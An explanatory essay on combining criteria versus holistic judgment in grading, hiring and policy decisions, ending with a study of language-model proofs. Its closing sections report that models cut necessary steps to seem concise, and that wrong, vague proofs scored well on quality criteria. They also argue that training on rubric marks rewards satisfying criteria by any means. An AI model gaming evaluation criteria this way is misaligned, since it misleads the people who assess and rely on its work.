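Dawes chose his examples to make a case. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared a formula with expert judgment. The experts always had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often more.

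| What the methods predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula's advantage was large for job performance and negligible for the last group, where the experts' figure is based on only 161 students. After the strictest correction for weights that fit one sample by luck, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse for any. In one sample of 38 students, faculty members did much better than the formula, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.54.

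An earlier review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but they did substantially better in only 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

### Is an essay anything like a job applicant?

All these studies test predictions against outcomes, such as how long a patient lives or what grades a student gets. Sadler argues that the results don't transfer to grading, because no later event shows whether an essay deserved a B. He adds that marks for "originality" aren't measurements as test scores are, and that no evidence guides the choice of criteria or weights.

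His first reason matters most because it affects how we interpret an expert's inconsistency. Suppose a teacher usually gives evidence twice the weight of style, but grades one stylish essay higher than that policy would. She may have been in a good mood, or she may have seen something the policy misses. When experts predict job performance or grades, later results can show whether such a departure was noise or insight. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that experts' departures from their own usual weights add little or nothing to the accuracy of their predictions. For essay grading, there is no comparable later result to check the teacher's judgment against.

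But the Oregon study is closer to grading than Sadler's objection suggests. The formula predicted later overall impressions of each student, averaged over about six faculty members. So the study shows that adding up a few separate facts can predict a group's holistic judgment, and can do so better than a committee's earlier holistic judgment. Researchers could test essays the same way by having one group of readers give overall grades and another mark the criteria, then checking how well the criterion marks predict the average overall grade.

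The two groups would have to be different people. If the same teachers marked both, the marks for the parts would predict the mark for the whole very well, because many teachers adjust the parts to fit. Agreement on total marks would also be weak evidence, because, as Sadler notes, teachers often agree on a grade while disagreeing about the criteria. Adding marks makes this likely, since many combinations give a middling total. With two criteria marked from 0 to 10, a total of 20 requires full marks on both, but eleven combinations give a total of 10.

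Such a test would also treat the average holistic grade as correct, as Sadler points out, even though analytic grading was supposed to make that grade unnecessary. A university that accepts the average opinion of many readers as its standard could use criteria to estimate it with less work. One that thinks the readers are biased would need another standard, and it isn't clear what that could be.

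### Choosing a bullet

Even when nobody can score the final decision, splitting it into questions can let the people best able to answer each one do so. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in which the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets. They argued that the standard bullet too often failed to stop someone from shooting back. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts, and everyone argued for or against particular bullets.

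Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the questions. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and got three criteria: the chance of stopping a person from returning fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion, without deciding which mattered most. The policymakers couldn't agree how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The winning bullet was more likely than the standard one to stop an attacker and less likely to cause injury. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

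The equal weights gave avoiding harm about two-thirds of the total, because two of the three criteria were nearly the same. The experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, since both depend on how far the bullet penetrates. Sadler describes this kind of overlap in marking schemes. The overlap probably did little damage in Denver, because all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet in both stopping power and harm, and any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

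The method suits a bullet because experts can rate its few physical effects one at a time. It also relied on the policymakers to name everything they cared about before they saw the result.

### Rating the parts first and judging the whole last

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a method for decisions with more loose ends, such as whether to buy a competitor. They don't replace the holistic judgment with a sum, as Dawes would. They delay it:

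1. Before looking at the evidence, the company lists a handful of questions that matter to the decision, such as how much the purchase would save and how good the other firm's managers are.
2. People rate the answer to each question separately, using only the evidence on that question.
3. When all the ratings are finished, the board looks at them together and makes an overall decision.

In an ordinary board meeting, enthusiasm for one part of a deal tends to spread to the others. Investors who have just seen an impressive product may rate the managers more highly too. To prevent this, each chapter of the report to the board ends with a separate rating of how strongly that chapter's evidence favours the deal. Board members discuss the ratings one by one and may not comment on the deal in general until they have finished.

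The method doesn't give the criteria fixed weights. Kahneman and his coauthors say that executives reject such weights, partly because weights leave no room for interactions between the criteria. Questions that could rule out the plan on their own, such as whether a new technology works at all, come first. In this order, essay A would fail at once because it doesn't answer the question.

The evidence for the method comes from hiring. In 1956, as an officer in the Israeli Army, Kahneman found that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted very little. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction.

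That last result suggests that holistic judgment adds something once people have looked at the parts properly. It doesn't show that the method improves strategies, which are rarer than recruits and harder to score. Kahneman and his coauthors describe a venture capital firm that adopted the method and believes it has made several better investments as a result, but they acknowledge that measuring the effect will take years.

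This order reverses what Sadler found among teachers, who form the overall view first and fill in the criteria later. It resembles the modular method for checking written proofs, which also ends with an overall verdict informed by separate reports. But it doesn't answer all of Sadler's objections. A board can notice in its final discussion that a low price doesn't suit the chosen shops. If the thing that matters most is on nobody's list, though, no rating will prompt the board to discuss it.

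### Three judges and two criteria

When judges disagree, the outcome can depend on the order in which they work. Suppose a committee should approve a flood defence plan only if it is both affordable and effective.

| | Affordable? | Effective? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each criterion, the plan passes both by two to one, so the committee approves it. If the committee votes on the plan as a whole, it rejects the plan by two to one. The two results conflict even though every judge has reasoned correctly from her own opinions, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. With three criteria, the committee can approve a plan that all three judges would reject, because if each judge thinks the plan fails a different criterion, each criterion still passes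 by two to one.

Voting on the parts does not necessarily give the wrong answer. Suppose that whether the plan is affordable and whether it is effective are matters of fact, and that each judge has an 80% chance of being right about each, independently of everything else.

| Method | Approves a plan that is sound on both | Approves a plan that fails one |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on each criterion | 80% | 9% |
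| Vote on the whole plan | 70% | 7% |

Voting on each criterion separately approves more sound plans, and also more plans with one fault, than voting on the whole plan. It rejects fewer sound plans because a judge who is wrong about one criterion still votes correctly on the other, whereas in a vote on the whole plan that one mistake makes her reject it. If the two kinds of plan are equally common, voting on the criteria is right about 85% of the time, compared with 82% for voting on the whole plan.

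This advantage depends on the committee having agreed that the plan needs exactly these two things. If judge 2 also thinks the plan would ruin a village, she can express that in a vote on the whole plan but not in a vote on the two criteria. The same choice arises when a developer has several language models mark an answer against a list of criteria. A majority vote on each criterion can approve an answer that most of the models would have rejected.

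### Comparing whole works

Another approach, *comparative judgment*, drops the criteria, so nobody has to define quality or decide what a 7 out of 10 means. A judge looks at two whole works and says which is better. After many such choices, a statistical model gives each work a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often judges will prefer one work to the other.

Dawes points out that many important choices are comparisons anyway, since a city has to find the best site for an airport, not a perfect one. But a comparison doesn't show whether even the better work is good enough. It also gives the author no reasons, so it can't locate faults, which is the main strength of local checks.

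The model assumes that preferences line up on a single scale, and sometimes they don't. Suppose three chairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

- Comfort: A, B, C
- Cost: B, C, A
- Looks: C, A, B

A juror who prefers whichever chair does better on most criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These preferences form a circle, like the tennis players' results, so no chair is best. A jury that sees all three at once has to decide how much the differences matter, and no series of yes-or-no comparisons on single criteria can show that.

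### Proofs that are correct but not good

Whether a mathematical proof is correct depends on its steps, but a correct proof can still be clumsy, tedious or hard to follow. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) examined correctness and these other qualities separately in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, using 13 leading language models' solutions to 382 competition problems.

They first removed any solution that had a wrong answer or a step that didn't follow. A language model did this checking. On 200 solutions, its verdicts agreed with a more careful review 93.5% of the time. Petrov and colleagues then compared the remaining solutions in pairs, on criteria such as these:

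- *Conciseness*: how much of the text a strong model can cut without changing the argument.
- *Computational ease*: how far the proof avoids long calculations and lists of cases.
- *Cognitive simplicity*: how easy the argument is to follow.
- *Diversity*: how many different approaches a model takes in four attempts at the same problem.

They used pairs because some problems can't be solved without heavy calculation, so a proof that looks laborious may be the least laborious one possible. A checker who reads one line can't know whether a lighter proof exists, and even if the line is valid, she can't tell whether the proof needed it. Diversity can only be judged across several proofs, just as secrecy can only be judged across several runs of a program.

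Across the models, accuracy correlated only weakly with each of these four criteria (0.2 to 0.4). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was the fifth most accurate model, but its solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. A fifth criterion, whether a model can solve a problem with a method chosen by the user, correlated strongly with accuracy (0.89), but only correct solutions counted as successes on that criterion.

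Petrov and colleagues don't combine the criteria into one score. For every criterion except the fifth, they say that neither end of the scale is better for everyone. A short proof suits an expert who can fill in the gaps, while a student may need the longer one. Adding scores is unreliable when preferences reverse like this. The measurements are also limited because language models made most of the comparisons and each criterion is a proxy for only part of what mathematicians value.

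### Scoring well on the list

Petrov and colleagues then repeated the comparison without removing the faulty solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model at 93.4%, fell from second to seventh place for computational ease. Step-3.5-Flash, which solved only 34.3% of the problems, rose from seventh to first. Many of its wrong solutions were vague, high-level arguments that avoided the hard parts, so they contained very little calculation, and they looked like elegant proofs on every criterion.

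They also asked the models for proofs with particular qualities. When the prompt strongly urged brevity, a typical model's proofs became far more concise, but its accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points, and the worst-affected model's fell by 31.7. The models had shortened their proofs partly by leaving out necessary steps. A milder request achieved more than half of the gain in conciseness with half the loss of accuracy. Asking for lighter calculation or easier arguments usually lowered accuracy by only about two points.

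These results come from changing a prompt. Training a model on marks for a list of criteria, as developers do for open-ended tasks, gives it a stronger incentive than a prompt does to satisfy the list by whatever means earn the marks. Students who know the criteria in advance have a similar incentive. If they learned to exploit the criteria, they would produce the kind of essay Sadler describes, which does well on every criterion without being good.

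Petrov and colleagues could prevent vague proofs from winning because every proof first had to pass a separate test of correctness. Someone who grades essays or strategies can also start with pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the essay answers the question or whether the company can afford the plan. Those questions can filter out bad work, but many essays that pass will still be dull, and a reader has to judge the whole essay to tell the dull ones from the good ones.
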